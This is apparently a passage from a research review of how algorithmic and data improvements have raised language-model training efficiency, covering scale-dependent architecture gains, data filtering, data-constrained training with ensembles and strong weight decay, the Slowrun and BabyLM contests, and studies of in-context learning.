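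They then extrapolated their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the largest training runs of 2023. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to transformers gives a 725× gain, the corrected split 3.7×, and all the scale-independent changes together 2.6×. The total is 6,930×, within about a factor of 3 of the historical estimate. The two scale-dependent changes account for 89% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which is used because the gains multiply. At 2 × 10^23 FLOP, their figure for 2025, the total is 21,400×.

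*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates how much efficiency would have improved without the growth in compute. If every training run from 2017 to 2025 had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the efficiency gain would have been 155× instead of 21,400×, and efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of about every 7. Nearly all of the 155× gain would still have come from replacing the LSTM.

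### How far the curves can stretch

Gundlach and colleagues trained no LSTM with more than 10^17 FLOP, so their conclusion about 10^23 FLOP assumes the same straight line holds over another factor of a million in compute. Anson Ho, whose historical estimate they were trying to explain, calls this extrapolation heroic in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, though he thinks the results support scale dependence. A partial check at lower compute suggests that the line may, if anything, be too steep. For the largest models of 2017, the extrapolation makes transformers 91 times as efficient as LSTMs, while an earlier team that Gundlach and colleagues cite estimated 20 to 50 times at around 10^19 FLOP.

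The comparison may also have understated how well LSTMs can perform. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, cut the loss of one of their LSTMs from 6.5 to 5.9. Since one setting made that much difference, they could easily have missed another important one.

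Poorly tuned baselines have misled researchers before. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) compared ten carefully tuned optimizers at four model sizes. Proponents of newer optimizers had claimed that they train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the speedups were smaller and shrank with model size, from 1.4× at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1× at 1.2 billion. An experiment on small models would therefore overestimate how much these optimizers help larger ones, though it would underestimate the benefit of the transformer.

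Small experiments may also underestimate the gain from mixture-of-experts models. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant factor of 2, but Forethought cites two later estimates, 7× at 10^22 FLOP and 20× at 10^20 FLOP. These estimates differ widely, but in both the gain grows with compute.

So the close match with the 22,000-fold figure shouldn't carry much weight, because one of the two estimates is an extrapolation over many orders of magnitude and the other has the wide error margins and possible bias described earlier. The finding that transformers improve faster with compute than LSTMs comes from direct measurement, and it would hold even if the total were wrong by a factor of 10.

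### The argument that most progress is data progress

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same web text, so their experiments don't directly measure the effect of better data. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that better data accounts for much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress, and Epoch AI considers his the best case for this view. Companies used to train on web pages with little filtering. They now select, rewrite or generate text to suit the tasks they want models to perform, and they pay experts to write more. Surge AI, one supplier of such material, had revenue of more than $1 billion. Millidge also points to Qwen3, a Chinese model that performs far better than Meta's much older Llama 2 even though their architectures are nearly the same.

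The Qwen3 comparison is weaker than it looks, because Qwen3 was trained on more text as well as text better suited to the tests, and processing more text takes more compute. Ho is also doubtful because some historical studies tried to leave out distilled models and synthetic text and still found very fast progress. But Ho notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent inventions do.

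Millidge relies mainly on professional experience and offers no detailed measurements, but does propose a test that trains an older and a newer recipe with the same compute, each on both older and newer text.

### Seven recipes crossed with seven text collections

In September 2026, Patel and Han published an experiment of this kind, using one publicly documented model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The collections range from OpenWebText, made up of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, whose makers used a trained classifier to pick useful pages from a huge web crawl. Patel and Han trained models at five levels of compute, from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and looked for the best split between model size and data at each level.

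Patel and Han compared models by their scores on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests, because comparing them by loss would unfairly favor models trained on text similar to the test text. They measured how much less compute a newer recipe or text collection needed to reach a given score. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for six years of better recipes.

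Patel and Han also compared the 2019 recipe on 2019 text directly with the 2025 recipe on 2025 text. The joint gain was 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, which is less than the 44× obtained by multiplying the separate gains. So once a developer had the new text, the new recipe added only a further gain of about 1.25×.

This is compatible with another of their results, that the effects of recipe and text on scores were mostly additive. When they scored all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, giving each recipe and each collection a fixed number of points explained 88% of the variation. How much compute a point equals depends on how fast the score rises with compute. Suppose the new recipe adds 2 points on any text. If the score on the old text rises by 1 point per doubling of compute, those 2 points equal two doublings, or 4×. If the score on better text rises by 4 points per doubling,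 they equal half a doubling, or about 1.4×. Additive gains in points become multiplicative gains in compute only if every combination gains the same number of points per doubling. The additivity result also comes from one level of compute and a single training run per combination, so it doesn't rule out some real interaction.

Models trained on The Pile, an influential text collection that includes medical papers, computer code, court opinions and patents, needed more compute to reach the same OLMES scores than models trained on its predecessor, OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because OLMES consists mostly of questions in ordinary English prose, which code and patents do little to prepare a model for. The 12.0× therefore measures how well text prepares small models for these tests, and a test of programming might rank the collections differently.

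Patel and Han acknowledge other limits. Their largest runs used about one fifty-thousandth of the compute used to train Gopher. They tuned the learning rate but few other settings. They left out synthetic text and material written by experts, which now matter a great deal to companies, and most of their datasets are selections from the same web crawl. They also think that compute efficiency understates the value of the recipes, because much of the work on recipes went into keeping very large training runs from failing, which hardly benefits a small run.

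### Whether the data gains last at scale

A small model has little capacity, so a page of spam in its training text takes up room it needs for something useful. Patel and Han suspect that large models can absorb the spam and still learn the rest. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested this with a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They trained models of various sizes on the raw sample and on five filtered versions of it, often for many passes through the same text.

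With little compute, the raw text gave the worst results. For models of 330 million parameters or more, it overtook all five filtered versions after enough training. Even real documents with their words randomly shuffled eventually helped models of that size, probably because the models could still learn which words tend to occur together. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse with any proportion of shuffled documents.

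Mohri and colleagues predict from experiments with larger samples that training on a pool of 240 trillion tokens of raw web text would beat training on a standard filtered version at about 10^30 FLOP. That is around ten thousand times the compute of today's largest training runs, if those use about 10^26 FLOP. Filtering should keep saving compute for some time, but by a shrinking factor, so the 12.0× saving is not a reliable estimate for the largest models.

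### Byrnes's account and the nanochat check

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) tries to itemise all software progress. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who admits having no experience training language models, accepts that the transformer and the corrected data split were important, but estimates that all other improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018 total less than 10×, or roughly 30% a year. This estimate includes 2× or 3× for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5× for the smaller components that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and a guess of 2× for everything they did not examine.

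Byrnes puts the rest into other categories. Fitting software to particular chips can save a lot of money, but the savings are limited because nobody can use more than 100% of a chip. Better data saves compute, but Byrnes can't estimate how much. Methods for handling very long documents and training models to reason before they answer made models more useful in ways that a compute multiplier captures poorly.

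Byrnes checks the account against nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Karpathy estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about one six-hundredth of the cost. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for 6× of this, better learning algorithms for 5×, engineering for 2.5× and better data for 8×. Byrnes chose these factors so that they would multiply to 600, and only the hardware figure comes from a separate estimate. The account can therefore explain the saving, but so could a quite different division. Still, Patel and Han measured gains of similar size for recipes and data seven months later.

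One commenter on the essay listed 15 techniques in recent Chinese models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 that Gundlach and colleagues never tested, and credited the optimizer Muon alone with a gain of about 2×. A co-author of the paper replied that most of these techniques came after 2023, when the period studied ends. Ma's results also suggest that Muon's gain is smaller than 2× at larger sizes.

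The same commenter pointed out that Gopher, from 2021, needed about a tenth of the compute of two model families from 2023 to reach the same score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short descriptions. No published technique explains the difference. The commenter took this as a sign of large gains in algorithms, but Byrnes replied that DeepMind had trained Gopher on about 20 times as much text from books. Since the developers differed in both recipe and text, we can't tell from this comparison which one explains the difference in compute.

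Byrnes also thinks the estimate that required compute halves every eight months is mostly an artefact of scale dependence. Another commenter doubted this because the historical sample includes many models trained after 2018 with similar amounts of compute, and if the later ones were no better, the fit should show no progress among them. This argument is right in principle, but compute and release date rise together so closely in the sample that the fit can't separate their effects well.

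The most important reply is that Gundlach and colleagues, like Ho and colleagues before them, measured loss. A collection rich in textbooks and worked problems may make a model much better at answering questions while hardly improving its predictions of ordinary web pages. Better data may therefore have contributed more to useful abilities than the factor of about 3 that Gundlach and colleagues leave unexplained. Their results and those of Patel and Han can both be right, because the two sets of experiments hold different things fixed.

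Even data and algorithms are hard to separate when programs generate the training data. One commenter gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which learned entirely from games it played against itself. Those games were its data, but a better algorithm produced them.

### Saved compute and learning per token

Patel and Han got their 12.0× gain by changing the training text while keeping the recipe the same. The models were no better at learning, but they needed less compute because each token was more useful for learning the skills tested. The amount of raw text that developers need to collect may even have grown. One of the filters that Mohri and colleagues tested keeps only 2.1% of raw web text, so developers using it must collect nearly 50 tokens for every one they keep.

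The 3.7× gain from recipes is closer to a gain in learning from the same text, but it too is a saving in compute. If developers keep to about 20 tokens per parameter, training compute grows with the square of the number of tokens, so a recipe that cuts compute by a factor of 3.7 cuts tokens and model size by a factor of only about 1.9 each. Over six years, the text required falls by roughly 10% a year. Ho and colleagues' fit to the historical record implied a fall of about 60% a year, though it held model size constant and included better text in the gain.

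Epoch AI estimated from past image classification models that more than 75% of algorithmic progress had helped researchers use compute more effectively, and only a minority had helped them use data more effectively. None of the recipe experiments described here made text scarce, so they cannot show how much a model trained with a newer recipe would learn from a small collection of text if compute were plentiful.

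## Experiments with a fixed amount of text

The most direct way to measure data efficiency is to train models with competing methods on the same limited collection of text, without limiting compute. The method that reaches the lowest loss on held-out text is the most data-efficient.

Researchers began studying training with a fixed amount of text because pretraining compute is growing much faster than the supply of web text. If compute grows fourfold each year and developers keep to the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, demand for text would double every year while the supply stays nearly constant. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the supply will be close to exhausted by 2028. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), the largest training budgets already exceed the supply of unique high-quality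 text on the internet. When text runs out depends on how good it has to be and how often developers are willing to repeat it.

### Repeating the text

The simplest response to a shortage is to train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes were nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text, and that returns diminished rapidly after about 40. *Continually self-improving AI* reports that, at a much larger scale, a model trained twice on 200 billion tokens performed almost identically to one trained on 400 billion different tokens. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers may show a model high-quality documents as many as 30 times and poorer ones only once.

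However, repeating some text more than the rest can make training less compute-efficient. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) reports this effect when repeated text made up a tenth of the training tokens. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, and each result comes from a single training run.

Kim and colleagues found that too many passes over the same text make a model worse. When they trained a model of 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, its loss on held-out text fell for a number of passes and then rose. This is overfitting, in which a model memorises details of its training text that don't help it predict new text. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen it too, but they left out most of the affected runs when they fitted their formula, in which extra passes may stop helping but never hurt.

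### Stronger weight decay and averaged models

Kim and colleagues started from a standard recipe and chose the best learning rate and number of passes for each model size. A tenfold increase in parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. The best loss they could get from 200 million tokens was 3.75.

They then increased the weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter stays large only if the training text keeps pushing it up, which makes it harder for the model to memorise accidental details. Developers commonly use a value of 0.1. For the two largest models the best value was 3.2, more than 30 times as much. Once Kim and colleagues had tuned weight decay along with the other settings, each larger model did better than the one before, and the losses followed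 a simple curve:

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

Here N is the number of parameters in billions. As N grows, the first term approaches zero and the loss approaches 3.43, the limit of this recipe.

Training several models and averaging their predictions worked better still. The models in such an ensemble train on the same text with the same settings, but with different random starting values and a different order of documents. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each beat 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Kim and colleagues cite a theory that the data may contain several different clues to the right answer, and that a single model tends to learn only some of them. In line with this, ensembles did best when each model trained for about twice as many passes with half the weight decay, which left each one somewhat overfitted on its own.

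| Recipe | Estimated best loss | Text saving at the estimated limit | Text saving of the best trained model or ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1× | 1× |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29× | 2.09× (one model of 1.4 billion parameters) |
| Strong weight decay and averaging | 3.17 | 5.17× | 3.75× (five models of 1.4 billion parameters) |

An ensemble takes a lot of compute to use because every member has to run for each prediction. Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models into a single model of that size, which they trained on a mixture of text generated by the ensemble and the original 200 million tokens. The ensemble's loss was 3.32, the new model's 3.36, and that of the best ordinary model of the same size 3.57, so distillation kept 83% of the gain. Even distilling a single model into another of the same size lowered the loss to about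 3.43. Unlike with DistilBERT, the token count here includes all the outside text used to train both teacher and student.

The models with lower losses also gave better answers. On three tests of elementary science and physical common sense, the best ensemble did about 9% better than the best model trained with the standard recipe. Kim and colleagues chose their recipes before running these tests, so they can't have picked recipes to suit the tests.

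They also claim a much larger saving, 17.5×, for further training of an existing model on mathematical text. Eight averaged models trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6% on three mathematics tests, and one model trained on the full 73 billion scored 39.2%. But the larger run used another team's settings. Changing one setting, the number of examples per training step, raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, so some of the 17.5× comes from tuning the settings for the smaller runs but not for the larger one. The abstract of the version presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, omits the figure.

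### What the limit of a fitted curve can establish

Kim and colleagues compare recipes by their limits because a developer with unlimited compute would always choose the recipe with the lowest one. To turn losses into amounts of text, they fitted a curve for each recipe at 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. The curves have exponents of about 0.235 and level off at a loss of about 1.9. Going from 3.75 to 3.17 removes 31% of the loss above that floor, and the corresponding saving in text is roughly

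((3.75 − 1.9)/(3.17 − 1.9))^(1/0.235) ≈ 5

The small exponent also magnifies errors, though not disastrously. If the limit were wrong by 0.02, the saving would change by about 7%.

The limit for single models is well supported. At 1.4 billion parameters the curve is already within 0.04 of it, and repeating the runs with different random seeds moved the estimate by at most 0.02. The 3.17 is less certain because it rests on two extrapolations. Kim and colleagues trained ensembles of up to five models and estimated what infinitely many would achieve at each of four model sizes. They then fitted another curve to those four estimates to predict the result for infinitely large models. A curve with three adjustable constants can pass close to four points even if it has the wrong shape, so the 3.75×, which comes from models they trained, is more reliable.

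A limit also doesn't show whether a different method could do better. The 3.43 was the best that one recipe could approach, and averaging three small models beat it. Nor does a limit show how long the training would take. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), which covers 333 million to 3 billion tokens, getting the best result could require an impractical number of training steps, and because the steps have to run one after another, adding more chips does not remove the delay.

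The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues also predicts poorly here. Its terms for data and model size are separate, so it predicts that having less text raises the loss equally for small and large models. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that having less text raises the loss more for larger models, and proposed a formula in which data and model size interact. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) offers another replacement, which also predicts when a developer should stop repeating text and start paraphrasing it.

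Xu and colleagues also found a poorly tuned baseline, like those in Ma's comparison of optimizers. Diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden words, had seemed to learn more from scarce text than ordinary models, but most of this advantage came from using too little weight decay in the ordinary models. With the usual weight decay and 100 million tokens, a diffusion model of 257 million parameters reached a loss of 3.60 and an ordinary one 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the ordinary one 3.42. Hiding words still helped when added to well-tuned ordinary training, but only as much as having about 1.3 times as much text.

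### NanoGPT Slowrun

In February 2026 the company Q Labs started a public contest on this problem, *NanoGPT Slowrun*. Entrants train models on 100 million tokens from FineWeb, a public collection of web text, and the lowest loss on held-out text wins. One track has almost no limit on compute, and others allow 15 minutes, one hour or two hours on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. To measure an entry's data efficiency, Q Labs looks up how many tokens ordinary Nanochat models need to reach the same loss.

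The opening entry, from 26 February, was a single model with strong weight decay. Its loss of 3.402 corresponds to a data efficiency of about 3.9× on the reference curve that Q Labs later published. By 19 March Q Labs had reached 10× with an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models totalling 18 billion parameters. That is 180 parameters per token, whereas the compute-optimal advice is 20 tokens per parameter. Besides averaging the models' predictions, the entry used looping, which runs the text through the same middle layers several times to make the model deeper without adding parameters.

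*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) raised the figure to 12.9× in June. The method repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate within one long run and saves a copy of the model each time it settles, instead of training every member of the ensemble from scratch. Each new copy also learns to match the predictions of the one before. A small held-out sample then determines how much weight each copy gets in the average. The record run made 960 passes through the text and saved 480 copies.

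The 12.9× and Kim and colleagues' 5.17× are not directly comparable. Kim and colleagues measured against a recipe they had tuned for scarce text, including the number of passes. The Nanochat reference is much weaker when text is scarce, with a loss of 4.73 at 100 million tokens, so known remedies for overfitting were enough to produce the initial 3.9×. Contestants also keep testing their entries on the same held-out text month after month, and some changes may work better on that text than on other text.

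Other tests support a saving of roughly this size. Mandal and colleagues ran their models on the three science and common-sense tests that Kim and colleagues used, and the average score corresponded to a 16× saving. This estimate is imprecise, though. On one test, the 960-pass version scored lower than the 256-pass version despite having a lower loss.

### How much compute a saving costs

The Slowrun tracks show unusually clearly how much extra compute it takes to save text. This table lists the records as of late April and early May 2026, with the savings calculated from Mandal and colleagues' reference curve.

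| Track | Date of record | Chip-hours | Loss | Text saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 24 April | 2 | 3.332 | 4.4× |
| One hour | 26 April | 8 | 3.195 | 6.1× |
| Two hours | 4 May | 16 | 3.144 | 7.5× |
| Unlimited | 23 April | 2,176 | 3.001 | 12.1× |

Going from one hour to two multiplied data efficiency by about 1.2. Going from two hours to the unlimited record took nearly 140 times as much compute and multiplied data efficiency by only 1.6. Q Labs estimates that a small model can make one pass through the 100 million tokens in 30 seconds on the eight-chip machine. The 10× record took about 10,000 times as much compute as that single pass, and the 12.1× record took more than 30,000 times as much.

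Kim and colleagues' results imply that saving data takes a similar amount of extra compute. Their single large model made 8 passes through the text and reduced the data needed by a factor of 2.09. Their ensemble of five models, each making about 16 passes, used ten times as much compute and reduced the data needed by a factor of 3.75.

Better methods can reduce the compute needed to save data. In the one-hour track, the data saving rose from 3.9× to 6.1× in two months while training time rose only from 47 to 59 minutes, so most of the gain must have come from better methods. Mandal and colleagues matched an ensemble that had made 256 passes through the text with only 56 passes. Their compute fell by less than this 4.6-fold difference, probably about threefold, because each of their passes loops through more layers and also runs the previous copy of the model.

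### Writing new text from the old

A developer can also use spare compute to generate more training text from the text it already has. Yang, Zhang and colleagues first search the collection for pairs of related documents, such as a scientific paper and a program that implements its method. They then train a model to write one document of a pair when given the other. Finally, they run that model over the whole collection to produce many new documents, and train on the old and new documents together. The model that writes the new documents learned only from the same collection, so they add no knowledge from a stronger model trained on more text.

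Yang and colleagues tested the method on a model of 3 billion parameters, once with 10 billion different tokens and once with 50 billion. The comparison model repeated its text 20 times, so all models in each test processed the same total, 200 billion or 1 trillion tokens. Training on the new documents consistently gave better results than repetition and closed a significant part of the gap to a model with access to up to 20 times as much real text. The comparison matches compute by the number of training tokens, which leaves out the compute used to generate the documents. The work is still important evidence because it uses 250 times as much original text as Kim and colleagues' main experiment.

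### Training on cellular automata first

Lee and colleagues went further and used data with no language in it. Their data came from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all change step by step according to one rule, with each cell's next state depending on its neighbours. They used 12-by-12 grids with ten possible states per cell, and made a new rule for every example by filling a small neural network with random numbers. They kept only examples that a standard compression program could not shrink below half their size, since highly compressible ones are too simple. Before seeing any text, a language model learned to predict how the grids develop. Because every example follows a different rule, the model has to work out the rule from the preceding steps, and Lee and colleagues hoped this skill would carry over to language.

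After first training on 164 million tokens of grids, models of up to 3 billion parameters reached a perplexity 4% to 6% lower than ordinary models on several kinds of text. They also matched the ordinary models' final perplexity with up to 1.6 times fewer tokens, counting the grids. The grids prepared models better than the same amount of ordinary web text did.

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* casts doubt on this. Its experiments reproduced one of the gains, at 5.4%, with a 400-million-parameter model. Changing the random starting values of the numbers that represent each token then improved the ordinary model by 9.0%, and the grids' advantage disappeared. With the better starting values, adding grid training to a fixed amount of text still helped at 50 million and 100 million tokens, but not at 1 billion. When grid training took up part of a fixed compute budget, it never produced a lower loss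 than using the whole budget on text, even if that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens.

Larger models might still benefit. Lee and colleagues reported that the gain grew as their models went from 1.6 to 3 billion parameters, and *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* tested no model larger than 881 million. But given the result with the starting values, a convincing case would need a comparison with a well-tuned ordinary model of the same size.

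### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM, an academic contest held since 2023, also limits how many times a model may train on its text. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the 2026 rules. The Strict track allows a collection of 100 million words, near common estimates of what a child is exposed to, and the Strict-Small track allows 10 million. In both tracks, a model may train on at most ten times that many words in total, counting repetitions. A Slowrun entry that trains on its text hundreds of times would break this rule, so BabyLM leaves much less room to make up for limited text with more compute.

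The overall score is the average of nine measures. Seven test language and knowledge, with tasks such as choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, tracking an object that moves from place to place, and judging everyday physical actions. The other two compare the model with people by checking how well its predictions explain human reading times and whether it learns words in the order that children do.

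On 8 September 2026 the highest overall score in Strict-Small was 42.25. Qiushi Engine, an AI system from Zhejiang University, did the research behind that model by itself, including choosing the experiments. Its previous model had scored 42.02, and the best entry from anyone else had scored 41.80. The leading entries scored 67% to 73% on choosing the grammatical sentence, where guessing gives 50%. They scored 36% to 41% on everyday physical actions, where guessing gives 37.5%, so these models had learned some grammar but almost no physical common sense.

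None of the nine measures requires a model to write a passage, hold a conversation or solve a mathematical problem, the abilities that most interest forecasters. The score also can't be converted into an amount of text saved, because it has no reference curve like Slowrun's. A model can also raise its overall score by matching human reading times more closely, without becoming more capable.

### From millions of tokens to trillions

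Large commercial models train on trillions of tokens, several thousand times as much as any of the text collections in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The savings may persist at that scale, because the curves for different recipes have nearly the same exponent and floor, which means that the saving stays at about the same factor as the amount of text grows. But each curve is fitted to only four points between 200 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and extending it to 10 trillion multiplies the amount of text by more than 6,000. The benefit of the cellular automata was gone by 1 billion tokens, so a gain can vanish over a much smaller increase in text.

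Even if the factor holds, developers would not have enough compute for some years. Kim and colleagues' best trained ensemble used about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP on 200 million tokens. If model size grows in proportion to the text, compute grows with the square of the text, so the same recipe would need about 3 × 10^29 FLOP for 10 trillion tokens. That is about 3,000 times the compute of a 10^26 FLOP training run, or about six years of growth at fourfold a year. Achieving the 2.09× saving with a single model would take a tenth as much compute. Better methods could shorten the wait, as they have in Slowrun, and developers can use milder versions of these techniques sooner.

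None of these results is yet a trend that a forecaster could extend. The Slowrun records with unlimited compute run from February to June 2026. The data saving rose from 3.9× to 10× in the first three weeks, then to 12.9× over the next three months. Much of the early rise came from applying known techniques to a new contest and using over a hundred times more compute. The one-hour track is a better measure of discovery because its compute hardly changed, but it covers only two months. BabyLM has run for four years, but its scores aren't measured in amounts of text. Comparing Kim and colleagues' 5.17× from September 2025 with Mandal and colleagues' 12.9× from June 2026 would suggest that data efficiency more than doubled in nine months, but the two figures have different baselines, and one is an extrapolation to infinitely many models.

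## How much data a trained model needs to learn something new

Developers rarely train a model from scratch to give it a new skill. They start from one already trained on trillions of tokens, so they are usually concerned with how much extra data the new skill requires. This may be a handful of examples or the work of hundreds of experts, depending largely on how close the skill is to what the model has already learned.

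### A few examples in the prompt

Until 2020, the standard way to teach a language model a task was fine-tuning, or training it further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of solved examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that a large enough model can often do a task with far fewer. They gave OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 a prompt containing typically 10 to 100 solved examples, followed by a new case. Researchers call this form of in-context learning few-shot prompting.

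On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with as many examples as would fit in its input. The last score was the highest yet for a model answering from memory, including fine-tuned models. Larger models also tended to gain more from the examples.

The examples in GPT-3's prompt can't have taught it the answers to other trivia questions, though they may have shown it what sort of answer to give. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one it learned in training.

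"Scaling Laws for Transfer" (Hernandez et al., 2021) studied how much data pretraining saves. A natural measure is the data a pretrained model needs for a task, divided by the data a model of the same size needs starting from random parameters. A ratio of 1% means that pretraining reduced the task data needed by 99%, not counting the pretraining text.

### Learning a task or recognising it

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) made recognition look more likely. The prompts in one experiment contained examples with random answers in place of the correct ones, as if film reviews had been labelled "positive" or "negative" by tossing a coin. Accuracy on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell. The examples still showed which answers were possible, what the texts looked like and how to lay out a reply, and the models relied mostly on that information.

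In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) give a theory of why so few examples are enough. They assume that pretraining text is a mixture of many tasks, so a model that has learned the mixture only has to identify which task the prompt comes from. If each example rules out half of the remaining candidates, ten examples can pick out one task from about a thousand. On this account, the ten examples pick out a skill the model already learned from a great deal of text.

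It follows that a model should struggle with tasks outside the mixture. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* by giving a small transformer kinds of mathematical functions that were absent from its training. Its answers resembled the best fit among the kinds it was trained on, much as someone who knew only straight lines would draw one through points on a curve. De Wynter (2025) argues in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* that learning from a prompt meets the mathematical definition of learning. But in de Wynter's experiments, models relied on regularities in the prompt and generalised poorly, and their accuracy varied between tasks that were formally alike.

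*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) has the best evidence on the other side. It describes a transformer trained on no natural language. Each training sequence came from a different artificial language, so memorising any of them was useless. The model was then given real text in its prompt and predicted it byte by byte. Assigning equal probability to every possible byte would give a loss of eight bits per byte. The model's loss fell steadily with more context, reaching between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte after a million bytes, depending on the language.

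This model had never seen any English, so it can't have been recalling it. But the artificial languages it was trained on were built to resemble natural text statistically, so it had already learned some general patterns of language. One could say that it selects a language from the enormous range its training prepared it for, though with a range that wide, selecting differs little in practice from learning. It also needs much more data than few-shot prompting, since a million bytes of English is roughly 250,000 tokens.

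### Tests on new material

Testers can rule out recall by inventing the material. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) used a program to generate pairs of artificial languages with their own words and grammar. A model received the complete rules for both languages and had to translate a sentence from one to the other. GPT-5 was nearly perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew from a few dozen rules towards several thousand, which is about what a human language needs.

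The errors suggest that size was a bigger obstacle than novelty. Changing the word order made almost no difference, even when the new order is found in less than 1% of languages. The most common mistakes were choosing the wrong word from the list, making one up or leaving one untranslated. But the models did worse when the target language used Cyrillic or Hebrew letters, so familiarity still mattered.

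*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets harder and more realistic problems. Experts wrote 500 documents containing new knowledge, such as the laws of a fictional country or the manual for an invented product, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With them, the best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The ten models averaged 11.8% on tasks that required working out a law from data or reasoning about a simulated environment. OpenAI has released several stronger models since, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

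Models can score low on this benchmark even when they are able to grasp new ideas. Dou and colleagues found that many failures came from models ignoring something in the document. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that 71.6% of the requirements examined were stated outright in the task or its document. It also reports that twelve methods for helping models use the documents did little better than supplying the full text.

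Performance in unfamiliar programming languages depends heavily on the harness. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) uses deliberately awkward languages such as Brainfuck, whose programs consist of a few repeated symbols. Top models solved all 80 of its problems in Python or JavaScript but 0% to 11% in the awkward languages. Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, let coding agents run their programs and correct them. On four of the languages, GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%, while the weakest of the six agents scored 11.3%.

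The best agents often wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck instead of writing it directly. When Sharma and colleagues forbade this, GPT-5.4 went from 79 solved problems to 29 and Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. So the agents had adapted to the task without becoming fluent in the language. Describing this method in words hardly helped weaker agents, but a small library of Python helper code, with no solved problems in it, raised the number Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved from 12 to 64. These languages are rare on the web but not absent, so some of what the agents knew about them may have come from training.

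In *ConlangBench*, Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on translations between English and eight invented languages, including Klingon and Esperanto. A 9-billion-parameter model was fairly good at the languages with borrowed vocabulary from the start and improved smoothly. On languages whose words were made up from scratch, it performed poorly for the first 16,000 training tokens and then improved steeply. Those 16,000 tokens are very little text by the standards of pretraining, but the model already knew English and only had to learn how the new words and grammar relate to it.

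### Chess models that never trained on replies to check

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured more precisely how much data a new skill takes by leaving the skill out of training and adding it later. Their main example is chess. A player whose king is under attack is in check, and must move the king, capture the attacker or block the attack. Marosi and Antal trained transformers to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, but switched off the training signal whenever the player to move was in check, which happens on about 7% of boards. The replies to check stayed in the models' input, but the models were never trained to predict them.

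The resulting models were still fairly good at choosing replies to check. A model with 64 million parameters ranked the move actually played highest among the legal replies in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for a normally trained model and 30% by chance. But it hadn't learned that replying was compulsory, and it gave about half of its probability to moves that ignored the check.

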